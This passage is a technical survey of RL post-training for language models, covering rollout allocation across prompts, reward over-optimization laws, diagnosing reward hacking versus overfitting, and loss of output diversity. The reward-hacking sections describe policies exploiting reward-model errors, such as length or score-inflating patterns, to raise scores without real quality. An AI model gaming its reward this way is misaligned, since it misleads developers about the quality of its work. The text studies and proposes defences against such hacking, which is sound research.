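Dropping a prompt amounts to setting its K to zero. More generally, a developer can give each prompt i its own number of rollouts, K_i, and maximize the total expected signal under a budget of B rollouts:

$$\max_{K_1,\dots,K_P}\ \sum_{i=1}^{P}V(K_i,p_i)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_{i=1}^{P}K_i=B$$

Here p_i is the chance that the policy answers prompt i correctly, and V is the expected training value of the group. DART-Math also gave hard prompts more samples, but it sampled answers from a fixed model, whereas in online training p_i changes as the policy learns.

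This has the form of the knapsack problem, in which a container of limited capacity has to hold the most valuable set of items. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Knapsack RL*, use this value for a group:

$$V(K,p)=\big[1-p^{K}-(1-p)^{K}\big]\times p(1-p)^2$$

The first factor is the chance that the group provides a signal. The second approximates how much one update would raise p, and is largest at p = 1/3. The algorithm works as follows:

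1. In the first pass through the data, every prompt gets the same number of rollouts, and the software records each prompt's success rate.
2. For each later update, it takes 256 prompts and uses their success rates from the previous pass as estimates of p.
3. It calculates V for every prompt at every allowed K, for example from 2 to 128.
4. A dynamic programming routine finds the allocation with the highest total value for 2,048 rollouts, which takes one or two seconds.
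5. Prompts that the policy always solved get the minimum. Prompts that it never solved have an estimated value of zero, so they share whatever budget the others leave.
6. The policy generates the rollouts, the usual GRPO update follows, and the new success rates replace the old ones.

Suppose three prompts with p = 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9 share 24 rollouts, with a minimum of two each. Equal division gives each prompt 8, while the formula gives them 7, 15 and 2. The chance of an informative group rises from 57% to 79% on the hard prompt and falls from 57% to 18% on the easy one. The expected number of informative groups falls slightly, from 2.1 to 2.0, but the share of rollouts in informative groups rises from 71% to 80% because those groups are now larger. Li and colleagues report an improvement of 20–40% in this share, which does not by itself mean that more prompts contribute to each update.

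With the same number of rollouts, their method raised the average score on a set of mathematics and science tests by 3.8 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, 1.9 for Qwen3-4B-Base and 2.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct the paper reports a gain of 2.7, but its average for ordinary GRPO does not match the individual test scores, which imply a gain of about 0.6. The advantage was larger with a smaller budget. With 1,024 rollouts per update, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 45.5 with their method and 39.8 with ordinary GRPO, which needed 2,048 rollouts to reach about the same score as their method.

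Estimating difficulty this way takes no extra rollouts, but the estimates are outdated and rough. The policy changes during the 70 updates it takes to go through all 17,917 prompts, and a prompt that got two rollouts on the last pass has an estimate based on only two answers. The method gave some prompts as many as 93 rollouts, yet the number of prompts the policy never solved fell only from 3,793 to 3,596.

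### Other ways to estimate difficulty

Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, start from the variance of the gradient in rejection sampling. Their method, GVM-RAFT, trains on correct answers, of which prompt i yields p_i K_i on average. If G_i is the typical size of the gradient from one correct answer, the prompt's share of the variance is at most G_i²/(p_i K_i). For a fixed total number of answers, the sum is smallest when

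$$K_i\ \propto\ \frac{G_i}{\sqrt{p_i}}$$

When gradient sizes are equal, a prompt with p = 0.05 gets 4.2 times as many draws as one with p = 0.9. The easy prompt still yields 4.2 times as many correct answers as the hard one, but it would yield 18 times as many if both had the same K. Another term in the full formula reduces K_i towards zero for prompts that the policy almost never solves.

To estimate p_i and G_i, Yao and colleagues draw pilot answers for each prompt and compute gradients for the correct ones. In their main comparisons, the pilot used 8 or 32 answers per prompt, the same as the average number drawn for training. They report that training was two to four times as fast, measured in update steps. Unless the pilot answers are also used for training, they double the number of answers generated, which would cancel a twofold reduction in steps. Final accuracy rose from 36.4 to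 39.6 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model but only from 49.06 to 49.13 on a 7-billion-parameter one.

Both methods divide the budget within a batch or a short stretch of training. Zong, Wang and Jiang (2026), in *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training*, instead set one budget for the whole run. Their method, CERO, assigns prompt i the utility

$$U_i=1-e^{-\eta q_iR_i}$$

where R_i is the total number of rollouts the prompt has received so far, η sets how quickly returns diminish, and q_i is the expected value of p_i(1 − p_i) given the prompt's record. A new prompt starts with q = 0.17. After eight attempts, q is 0.23 if four were correct and 0.08 if none were. At each pass, a prompt gets the maximum number of rollouts if its estimated marginal value exceeds a common price, and none otherwise. The price rises when training uses up the budget too quickly and falls when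 it uses too little.

CERO also needs no pilot samples, although its record of past answers mixes recent ones with those from earlier, weaker policies. Zong and colleagues prove a bound on how far it falls short of the best allocation, but only for utilities that stay fixed during training. Average scores on four mathematics competitions were 1.5 to 6.0 points higher than with GRPO. Zong and colleagues report an improvement in every comparison, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 12.5% to 11.9% on one competition. The baselines also look low. The 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 10% and 14% on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams after GRPO, while Li and colleagues measured 25% on the two exams combined before any training. Different limits on answer length could explain this difference, so the gains in the two papers are not directly comparable.

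Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training*, avoid old estimates by choosing one rollout at a time. Their method, AdaRoll-GRPO, starts each batch with no assumption about difficulty and updates a probability distribution for each p_i after every answer. The value of a state (the counts of right and wrong answers so far) follows from the values of the states that could come next:

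$$V(\text{state})=\max_j\big[\hat p_j\,V(\text{state after a right answer to }j)+(1-\hat p_j)\,V(\text{state after a wrong one})\big]$$

Moradi Kalarde and colleagues work backwards from the end of the budget to compute a table of the best next prompt for every state. They do this once, before training, but the table's size limits the method to small batches. There are about 735,000 possible states with four prompts and 16 rollouts, and more than two trillion with eight prompts and 32 rollouts. Sampling in sequence also makes it harder to generate answers in parallel.

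Across 14 combinations of model and dataset, AdaRoll-GRPO improved on GRPO by an average of 4.2 points at equal rollouts, with gains from 0.2 to 11.2. The preferred version maximizes the smallest reward variance in the batch, so it gives many extra rollouts to questions the policy keeps answering correctly, whereas Li and colleagues give such questions the minimum. Both papers report gains, so the experiments do not show which prompts should get the extra rollouts.

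| Method | Basis for the difficulty estimate | Cost of the estimate | Average gain over equal K, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack RL, Li and colleagues | Success rate in the previous pass | No extra rollouts | 0.6 to 3.8 |
| GVM-RAFT, Yao and colleagues | Pilot answers | 8 or 32 answers per prompt, plus gradients | 0.1 and 3.2, not counting the pilot |
| CERO, Zong and colleagues | All earlier answers | No extra rollouts | 1.5 to 6.0 |
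| AdaRoll-GRPO, Moradi Kalarde and colleagues | Answers so far in the same batch | A table that grows steeply with batch size | 4.2 |

### How the batch can decide which method wins

*Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* keeps K the same for every prompt in a run and changes which prompts the policy trains on. Before training, the method has the untrained model answer every prompt eight times and sorts the prompts into nine bins by the number of correct answers. For each bin, it keeps an estimate of how widely rewards vary within a group, and the uncertainty of that estimate. To choose a prompt, it draws a random value from each bin's range of plausible estimates and takes a prompt from the bin with the highest draw. This is Thompson sampling, which usually picks the option with the highest estimate but sometimes tries an uncertain one. The method then updates the estimates with the observed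 rewards.

The study compares this curriculum with choosing prompts uniformly at random, in ten combinations of P and K. Each run trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems for 250 updates. Each method had at least three learning rates in each combination, with two runs per setting. The table gives accuracy on 500 held-out problems for the larger batches, with each method at its best learning rate. Before training, the model scored 37.54.

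| Rollouts per update | P × K | Uniform choice | Thompson sampling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16 × 4 | 40.48 | 41.12 | +0.64 |
| 64 | 8 × 8 | 40.24 | 42.25 | +2.01 |
| 64 | 4 × 16 | 41.64 | 41.31 | −0.33 |
| 128 | 32 × 4 | 40.87 | 42.94 | +2.07 |
| 128 | 16 × 8 | 41.43 | 42.30 | +0.87 |
| 128 | 8 × 16 | 41.45 | 42.25 | +0.80 |
| 128 | 4 × 32 | 41.59 | 42.53 | +0.94 |

The best division between prompts and rollouts depends on how the developer chooses the prompts. Choosing them uniformly at random worked best with few prompts and many rollouts each, while Thompson sampling worked best with 32 prompts and four rollouts each. With random prompts, the only way to reduce the share of groups without a signal is to increase K, the number of rollouts per prompt. That share fell from 62% at K = 4 to 31% at K = 32. A method that already picks prompts of medium difficulty has less need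 for a large K and can spread its rollouts over more prompts.

Thompson sampling showed a clear advantage at 32 × 4 but none at 4 × 16, so a study that tested only one of these settings would have reached a conclusion that depended on which it chose. A single run has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so the deficit of 0.33 is compatible with no difference, while the two gains of about 2 points are harder to attribute to chance.

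The learning rate matters as much. At 8 × 8, the best rate for Thompson sampling was eight times the best rate for uniform choice, while at 4 × 32 it was half. The average advantage of Thompson sampling was 0.26 points when both methods used a rate of 0.00001 and 1.31 points when both used 0.00002, though the two averages cover different sets of combinations. With 4 × 4 batches, doubling the rate from 0.00001 lowered the score of uniform choice from 40.95 to 36.89, below the untrained model. A badly chosen rate for the baseline can therefore create a gap larger than any in the table.

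Earlier comparisons may have this problem. The author knew of no previous study of selection methods that varied P against K or tuned the learning rate for each combination. Li and colleagues tested three budgets, but always with 256 prompts per update. Moradi Kalarde and colleagues list one learning rate per model for all methods. The gains these studies report may be real for the settings they used, but a uniform baseline could be stronger if its learning rate and its division of the batch between prompts and samples were tuned.

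The study's results also cast doubt on the usual explanation for such gains, that they come from removing groups without a signal. Thompson sampling removed between 55% and 96% of these groups, but the share removed did not correlate with the gain in accuracy. The gain correlated much more strongly with the variety of difficulty within an update (0.88). Directly increasing that variety improved accuracy by less than this correlation predicted, so variety may not be the cause.

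Simpler selection recovers part of the benefit. At 8 × 8, removing the prompts that the untrained model always or never solved raised accuracy from 40.24 to 41.22. Generating answers for random prompts and discarding the groups that gave no training signal, as the DAPO algorithm does, gave 42.51 but took 137 rollouts per update instead of 64. These figures exclude the 303,760 rollouts used to measure difficulty beforehand, about 19 times as many as the 8 × 8 training run used. Measuring difficulty is worthwhile only if many runs share the measurements or an estimate that takes less compute works nearly as well. The gain also depends on the training setup, since doubling the size of the LoRA weights reduced it from 2.01 points to 0.48.

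Most of these methods rely on rewards that only mark an answer as right or wrong. The Thompson-sampling study also trained a financial research agent whose reports received graded scores, which are closer to the scores of a preference reward model. All samples received the same reward in only 1.1% of groups, and the spread of scores was similar across most questions, so there was less reason to prefer one question to another. In a single run of each method, the curriculum matched the final score of choosing questions uniformly with 45% of the rollouts, but did not exceed it. If a reward model's scores vary about equally on every prompt, their spread gives a developer little basis for unequal K, and novelty or average reward may be more useful for choosing prompts.

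## Reward hacking as candidates or prompts increase

Reward hacking is a rise in the reward model's score without a matching rise in true quality. Picking the highest-scoring of K answers makes this more likely, since an answer can score highest because it is good or because the reward model overrates it.

### How selection picks up errors

Suppose an answer's score is its true quality q plus an error e, where q and e are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 200 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 200 answers has an expected score of 3.88.

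Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula that divides this score between quality and error. For an answer with score s,

$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid s]=\frac{V_q}{V_q+V_e}\,s$$

where V_q and V_e are the variances of quality and error. They are equal here, so 1.94 of the 3.88 is quality and the other 1.94 is error. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

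The chosen answer's expected quality still rises with K, from 0.40 at K = 2 to 0.82 at K = 5, 1.59 at K = 50 and 1.94 at K = 200. The errors make selection less efficient, since a perfect scorer would reach 1.94 with about 24 answers instead of 200. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2, the expected score at K = 200 would be 6.14, of which only 1.23 would be quality. Even then, the only drawback of a larger K would be the extra compute. But Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall in their experiments, and concluded that independent normal errors could not fully explain this.

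### Errors that reverse the gain

Now suppose that one answer in 1,000 contains a pattern that the reward model overrates so badly that it scores the answer above every ordinary one. These answers are of average quality, and the reward model scores all the others as before.

| K | Chance that the pool contains a badly overrated answer | Expected quality of the chosen answer | The same without such answers |
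|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 5% | 1.51 | 1.59 |
| 200 | 18% | 1.59 | 1.94 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.84 | 2.29 |

At K = 1,000, the chosen answer scores far higher than the best of five but is only about as good. A developer who tested only K = 5 would not notice this problem.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. If errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently heavier tails than quality does, the expected quality of answers above a score threshold falls back to the average as the threshold rises. If the errors have light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit instead. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once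 it becomes a target.

A KL penalty does not rule this out. When the reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can increase its average reward without limit while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy, by rarely giving extremely high-scoring answers. To check for heavy tails in a real reward model, Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 answers from a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. The scores were roughly normal. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found none that would make such a policy worthwhile, though it covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

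Light-tailed errors can still cause reward hacking if they depend on an answer's quality. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, quality has a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores answers exactly if their quality is more than one standard deviation from the average. For the rest, its errors have a standard deviation of 2 and average zero at every level of quality. Yet a score above 6 is about a million times more likely to come from a mediocre answer with a large error than from an answer whose quality is above 6. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence, rather than heavy tails, explains the decline that Gao and colleagues observed.

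Length is a familiar source of dependent errors. If longer answers in the reward model's training data are usually better, the model may learn to reward length itself. The longest answer in a small pool is probably still of ordinary length, and choosing it may help. The longest of several thousand may be longer than any in the training data, and long enough that extra words make it worse. In that case, quality rises with K at first and then falls.

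### Over-optimization laws

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall with GPT-3 models. Human judgements were too expensive for the purpose, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, took the place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and scored the resulting answers with the gold model. For best-of-K, the gold score followed

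$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where α and β are constants fitted for each proxy, and KL comes from the best-of-K formula, log K − (K − 1)/K. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the peak is at a KL of 4, or K of about 150. At K = 60,000 the gold score is then slightly lower than at K = 5. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data up to K = 1,000, then ran an experiment up to K = 60,000 to test it, and the prediction held.

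Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so their gold scores fell more slowly. More comparisons also helped. A single pass over four times as many comparisons gave a substantially better gold score, but four passes over the original set did no better than one.

For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve was d(α − β log d). Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-K for the same gain, so a KL value that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other. KL also grew with the number of updates. At a fixed number of rollouts, a larger group size K means fewer updates, which might limit hacking, but Gao and colleagues did not vary the group size.

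They could not find a clean law for the amount of comparison data, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one. For each proxy, the paper takes the highest gold-score gain over all values of K up to 8,192, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. This peak rose linearly with √(log M) as the number of comparisons M grew from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, the linear fit explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a fit in log M and 80.3% for one in √M.

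The additional comparisons all came from new prompts, so adding prompts to the reward model's training data raised the quality selection could reach, though by less and less. The paper's theory also suggests letting the KL limit grow with log M. Because the KL of best-of-K is about log K − 1, the largest useful K would then grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

### Over-optimization without a reward model

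DPO trains directly on preference pairs, but it can over-optimize too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, with seven strengths of KL penalty, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, and the curve from Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments fitted them well. The smallest model over-optimized almost at once, while the largest was more robust, especially with IPO.

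With a weak KL penalty, most runs of the largest model reached their highest win rate a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, so the decline began before training repeated any pair. Neither the training loss nor the share of pairs that the policy ordered correctly tracked the win rate, so these statistics did not reveal the decline. Penalizing length did not prevent it.

This happens partly because the DPO loss depends only on the answers in the pairs. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that has three possible answers and two judgements, one ranking the first answer above the second and the other ranking them the opposite way. The loss is at its minimum if the policy gives each of those two answers half of the time, but also if it always gives the third answer, which nobody has judged. Real datasets cover only a tiny fraction of all possible answers,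 and would still do so after any practical increase in K or n.

### Best-of-K with thousands of candidates

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a limit on how far best-of-K can fall short of an ideal policy. Without its constants and a logarithmic factor, the limit is

$$\frac{C}{K}+\varepsilon\sqrt{K}$$

C is large if the ideal policy often gives answers that the starting policy rarely gives, and ε is the reward model's typical error on the starting policy's answers. As K grows, the first term falls because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer, and the second rises because the pool is also more likely to contain a badly overrated one. The best K is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), so it is about 4.6 times as large if the reward model has a tenth of the error. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss actually grows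 in proportion to ε√K.

They tested K = 8,192 with four reward models on questions with known answers. The figures are percentage changes in the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, compared with a single answer. They used the mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

| Reward model | Parameters | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
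| Gemma | 2 billion | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| Llama | 3 billion | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

Only the weakest reward model made best-of-K worse than no selection, and on MMLU that drop was barely larger than the margin of error. A gain at K = 8,192 shows that a huge pool is not always harmful, though a smaller K might give a larger gain.

Huang and colleagues' own method is more cautious than always taking the top answer. It draws an answer at random, favoring those with higher scores, and a separate setting limits how strongly the scores count. With the OpenAssistant model, it turned the 5.6% loss on GSM8K into a 0.9% gain. With ArmoRM it had no advantage (12.4% against 13.1%). *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also found that accuracy on GSM8K rose and then fell with K under ordinary best-of-K. It proposes another cautious rule, under which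 accuracy kept improving.

Khalaf and colleagues look for the hacking threshold, the value of K at which true quality peaks. They state a theorem that, as K grows, expected true quality either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. The theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose that answers are good below the 50th percentile of score, bad from the 50th to the 90th, good from the 90th to the 99.99th, and bad above that. The chance of choosing a good answer then falls from 60% at K = 1 to 40% at K = 3, rises to 88% at K = 20, and eventually drops to nearly zero. The claim does hold for best-of-K if quality rises with the score up to some point and falls beyond it, which is the case that matters most in practice.

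Their procedure for finding the threshold is useful either way. A developer scores one sample of answers with both the reward model and a better judge, and ranks the answers by the reward model's score. If r(u) is the judge's average rating at percentile u, the expected true quality for any K is

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,K u^{K-1}\,du$$

so one set of judgements is enough to compare every K. In a synthetic test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, they made the reward model wrong only about the top 5%. Best-of-5 picks an answer from that top 5% in 23% of cases, and best-of-50 does so in 92%. From a K of about 50, a softer selection rule with a well-chosen setting gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-K.

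### Whether more prompts help

Adding prompts helps against some scoring errors and not others. The best of 200 answers to a prompt may score highest because of a random error. Such errors are unrelated from one prompt to the next, so they largely average out when a policy is trained on thousands of chosen answers. But if the reward model overrates bulleted lists, the chosen answers to all the prompts will tend to contain lists, and the policy will learn that habit more reliably as prompts are added.

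The reward-model term in Tang and colleagues' bound does not shrink as n grows either. They show that the factor multiplying the reward model's error is at most the product of two others. The first measures how far the prompts differ from those in the reward model's training data, and the second measures how far the policy's answers differ from the answers in that data. If these are 1.5 and 2, the error in deployment can be up to three times as large as in training. New prompts from fields absent from that data increase the first factor, so a larger n can make hacking worse.

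Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to improve online training at ByteDance by adding prompts. They had one million and collected about five million more, mainly from open sources (one of the paper's captions gives six million). For most tasks, a generative reward model, which is a language model that compares two answers, scored the policy's answer against a reference. The reference was a known correct answer for reasoning tasks and the best of K answers from the supervised model for other tasks. A score of 0.5 meant the two answers were equally good.

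Adding prompts did not improve the overall test score of a model of about 25 billion parameters, which was 37.7 with both the original and the enlarged set. With the enlarged set, performance peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined. About 90% of the new prompts had scores above 0.5, which suggested that the policy already beat the references. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that many high-scoring ones were worse than the references and contained patterns that inflated the score. Hacking was more frequent and severe at higher scores.

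Their remedy, Pre-PPO, keeps only the new prompts with the lowest scores, after adjusting for differences between subject areas. They added the lowest 10%, about 500,000 prompts, to the original million. They also trained on programming and mathematics first, because tests and known answers make those tasks harder to hack. The table compares the combination of both changes with ordinary PPO on the original prompts.

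| Model and test set | Original prompts | Pre-PPO and early mathematics and programming |
|---|---|---|
| 25 billion parameters, first test set | 37.7 | 38.8 |
| 25 billion parameters, harder test set | 23.9 | 25.1 |
| 150 billion parameters, first test set | 49.7 | 50.8 |
| 150 billion parameters, harder test set | 34.0 | 35.4 |

Human evaluators also rated the larger model trained this way higher, at 67.6 overall against 64.4. Most of the gain seems to come from Pre-PPO, which alone raised the larger model's score on the harder test set to 35.1. In the smaller model, Pre-PPO made no difference for the first 2,000 steps. After that, the ordinary run levelled off while the Pre-PPO run kept improving until step 4,000, as one would expect if the selected prompts delayed hacking.

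Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results than keeping 10%, and Shen and colleagues conclude that good prompts are scarce. They do not report a run with a random 10% of the new prompts, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from choosing low-scoring prompts and how much from adding fewer. They used the first test set to pick the best checkpoint, so the human evaluation is stronger evidence than the gains on that set.

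Pre-PPO favors low-scoring prompts, whereas Xiao and colleagues got better results from DPO after removing them. The two scores measure different things. In Pre-PPO, Shen and colleagues compared each answer with a strong reference for the same prompt, so a low score means the policy still has something to learn from that prompt. Xiao and colleagues averaged raw rewards, which can be low just because the reward model gives low scores to that type of request.

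In Shen and colleagues' experiments, the type of reward mattered more than the number of prompts. On tasks checked by programs, for example by running code, test scores rose throughout training. With a generative reward model and known correct answers, they rose until about step 2,800. Without correct answers, they rose only until about step 2,100 and then fell.

### Telling hacking from overfitting

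A win rate may rise and then fall because the policy is exploiting the reward model or has overfitted a small set of prompts. In DPO, the cause may also be badly chosen pairs, as when Xiao and colleagues paired the best of 400 answers with the worst. Gao and colleagues note that overfitting is also a case of Goodhart's law, in which the measure is the score on a finite sample. Each cause has a different remedy: a better reward model or earlier stopping for hacking, more prompts for overfitting, and a new selection rule for badly chosen pairs.

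To separate them, a developer can sample fresh answers from several checkpoints, to both training prompts and new ones, and have the reward model and an independent judge score them. These are the patterns to expect after the win rate has peaked:

| Cause | Reward model, new prompts | Independent judge, training prompts | Independent judge, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Rises | Stalls or falls | Stalls or falls |
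| Overfitting to a small prompt set | Stalls or falls | Rises | Stalls or falls |
| Badly chosen DPO pairs | Stalls or falls | Stalls or falls | Stalls or falls |

The judge has to make different errors from the reward model. If both overrate long answers, hacking by length will look like real progress, so a length-controlled win rate or human ratings are safer. Measuring KL from the starting policy at each checkpoint also helps, because two runs with the same number of updates may have moved very different distances from it.

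Another way to test for badly chosen pairs is to change the rejected answers and keep the chosen ones. When Xiao and colleagues did this with pools of 400, the win rate recovered by 7 points, so overrated chosen answers cannot have been the main cause of the decline. The overfitting that Cheng and colleagues saw with 500 mathematics problems is also unlikely to be hacking, since their rewards depended on correct answers. Hacking is a plausible cause of the fall on AlignBench at K = 16 in Hou and colleagues' experiments, because a learned reward model supplied the scores, but confirming it would require the reward model's scores on new prompts and an independent judge's ratings on the training prompts.

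A direct test of how K and n affect hacking would hold the total number of answers fixed, train a policy at each division, and track scores from both the reward model and a separate, stronger judge. Several experiments come close, but none does all of this. Song and colleagues fixed the total, but their judge was closely related to the reward model used for training. Jinnai and Honda had a separate judge, but their runs with large K also had far fewer training pairs, which could explain the poor results even if no hacking occurred. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* has the strong judge and the widest range of K, but it uses its prompts to train the reward model, does not fix the total number of answers, and trains no policy on the selected answers.

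## Effects on the diversity of outputs

Preference training can raise a policy's win rate while making its answers less varied. The win rate does not measure this loss of variety because the judge sees only one of the policy's answers to each prompt. The loss matters to a user who asks for ten story ideas, and it matters for further training because best-of-K and group baselines both depend on differences among answers to the same prompt.

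### Variety within a prompt and across prompts

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, distinguish two kinds of diversity. Per-input diversity is the variety among several answers to one prompt. It is low when a policy explains why the sky is blue in the same words every time, even if its answers about tax law look different. Across-input diversity is the variety among answers to many prompts, with one answer per prompt, and it is low when a policy turns every answer into a bulleted list.

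The simplest measures of diversity count n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. A set of answers with many distinct n-grams is varied in its wording. BLEU, a machine translation score, measures the n-gram overlap between a text and a reference. Self-BLEU compares a policy's answers with one another, so a high value means little variety. These measures treat two paraphrases of the same idea as different. Embedding distance is better at detecting such repetition because, like the distance in AEPO, it compares vectors that represent the answers' meanings. It equals 1 minus the average cosine similarity of these vectors.

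For tasks with checkable answers, researchers often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, averaged over all problems. (This k is the number of attempts at test time, not the K used in training.) For a single problem it is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that one attempt is correct, the same formula as for getting a usable answer in rejection sampling. Suppose one policy solves every problem half of the time, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but at k = 16 the first reaches almost 100% and the second stays at 50%. Pass@k therefore measures how many problems a policy can solve given enough attempts. It doesn't measure how many ways the policy can solve each one, so a policy that always gives the same correct solution to a problem still gets a perfect score.

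### How imitating the best answer narrows a policy

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, all equally likely and each with a different reward. The best of K samples is the highest-reward answer unless none of the K samples is that answer, so the probability of selecting it is 1 − (3/4)^K. The table gives the probability of selecting each answer. The last column gives the effective number of answers, which is the number of equally likely answers that would have the same entropy.

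| K | Top answer | Second | Third | Worst | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 2.2 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.01 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 1.1 |

A policy that learned to reproduce the selected answers exactly would have these probabilities after training. The second answer almost disappears at K = 16, even if it is nearly as good as the top one, because best-of-K uses only the order of the scores. Repeated rounds also narrow the policy quickly. The probability of not producing the top answer is (3/4)^4 after one round at K = 4 and (3/4)^16 after a second, so two rounds at K = 4 narrow the policy as much as one round at K = 16.

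Adding prompts at the same K leaves these probabilities unchanged. But with one selected answer per prompt, many passes over a small dataset can teach a policy to repeat that answer even at K = 1. A larger n reduces this kind of narrowing if it leads to fewer passes.

Keeping several good answers can have the opposite effect. If the top two answers are both acceptable and the developer keeps every acceptable one, each makes up half of the kept answers on average, whatever K is. The chance that both appear in the training data rises from 43% at K = 4 to 98% at K = 16. The same sixteen draws can therefore teach the policy one answer or two, depending on the selection rule. Keeping one copy of each distinct solution, as Yuan and colleagues did in mathematics, gives rare solutions more weight than they had in the original policy. Across prompts, though, keeping every good answer brings back the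 bias towards easy prompts.

### Measurements before and after preference training

Kirk and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, then sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The model trained by reinforcement learning had much lower per-input diversity than the supervised model, both in n-grams and in embedding distance. Its across-input diversity was only slightly lower. A stronger KL penalty reduced per-input diversity further.

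Kirk and colleagues also tested best-of-16 selection from the supervised model without further training. Its across-input diversity was similar to or higher than the supervised model's. This is consistent with the four-answer example, because different posts need different summaries even if the summaries of a single post vary little. Testing the narrowing effect would require the per-input diversity of best-of-16, which they do not report.

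*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed 13 versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter open model, through its training stages, sampling 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. The average embedding distance between answers was 0.32 for the base model, 0.12 for the finished reasoning model and 0.11 for the finished model that answers directly. On story prompts, the reasoning model's embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20 while its n-gram diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so its stories became more similar even though their wording became more varied. By contrast, *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* found less variety in wording and syntax after preference tuning, which makes n-gram measures an even less certain guide to diversity.

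The reasoning model lost most of its diversity before preference training began. Supervised training on answers from two teacher models removed 62% of the base model's embedding diversity, and DPO removed another 4%. For the direct-answer model, whose supervised data came from more sources, supervised training removed 38% and DPO removed 23%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of sources, because the direct-answer model started from the reasoning model's supervised checkpoint and the datasets differed in other ways. Karouzos and colleagues nevertheless recommend collecting answers from several different models.

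Wrong answers also add diversity, so a decline in diversity does not always harm the user. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on correct answers only. On a test of instructions with checkable constraints, 83% of the decline remained. On the programming test HumanEval, less than 10% remained, so most of the decline there came from removing errors.

Extra attempts are less useful when the answers are similar. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers improved the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the finished reasoning model's by only 0.4. The reasoning model was already 93% accurate, which left little room for improvement, but its answers were also nearly identical in meaning. These measurements show where diversity disappears, but none of them varies K or n, so they don't show how either affects diversity.

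### More answers per prompt at the same total

Song and colleagues varied K and n at a fixed total and plotted the BLEU scores of the trained models' outputs. The distributions fluctuated with no consistent pattern across the divisions between prompts and answers. This is weak evidence that the division has no effect on diversity, because BLEU, which they used to check text quality, compares answers with a reference and does not measure how similar a policy's answers are to one another. A policy that writes one fixed answer can have the same average BLEU as a policy that writes ten different ones. The plot also covers only OPT-1.3B with the ranking loss.

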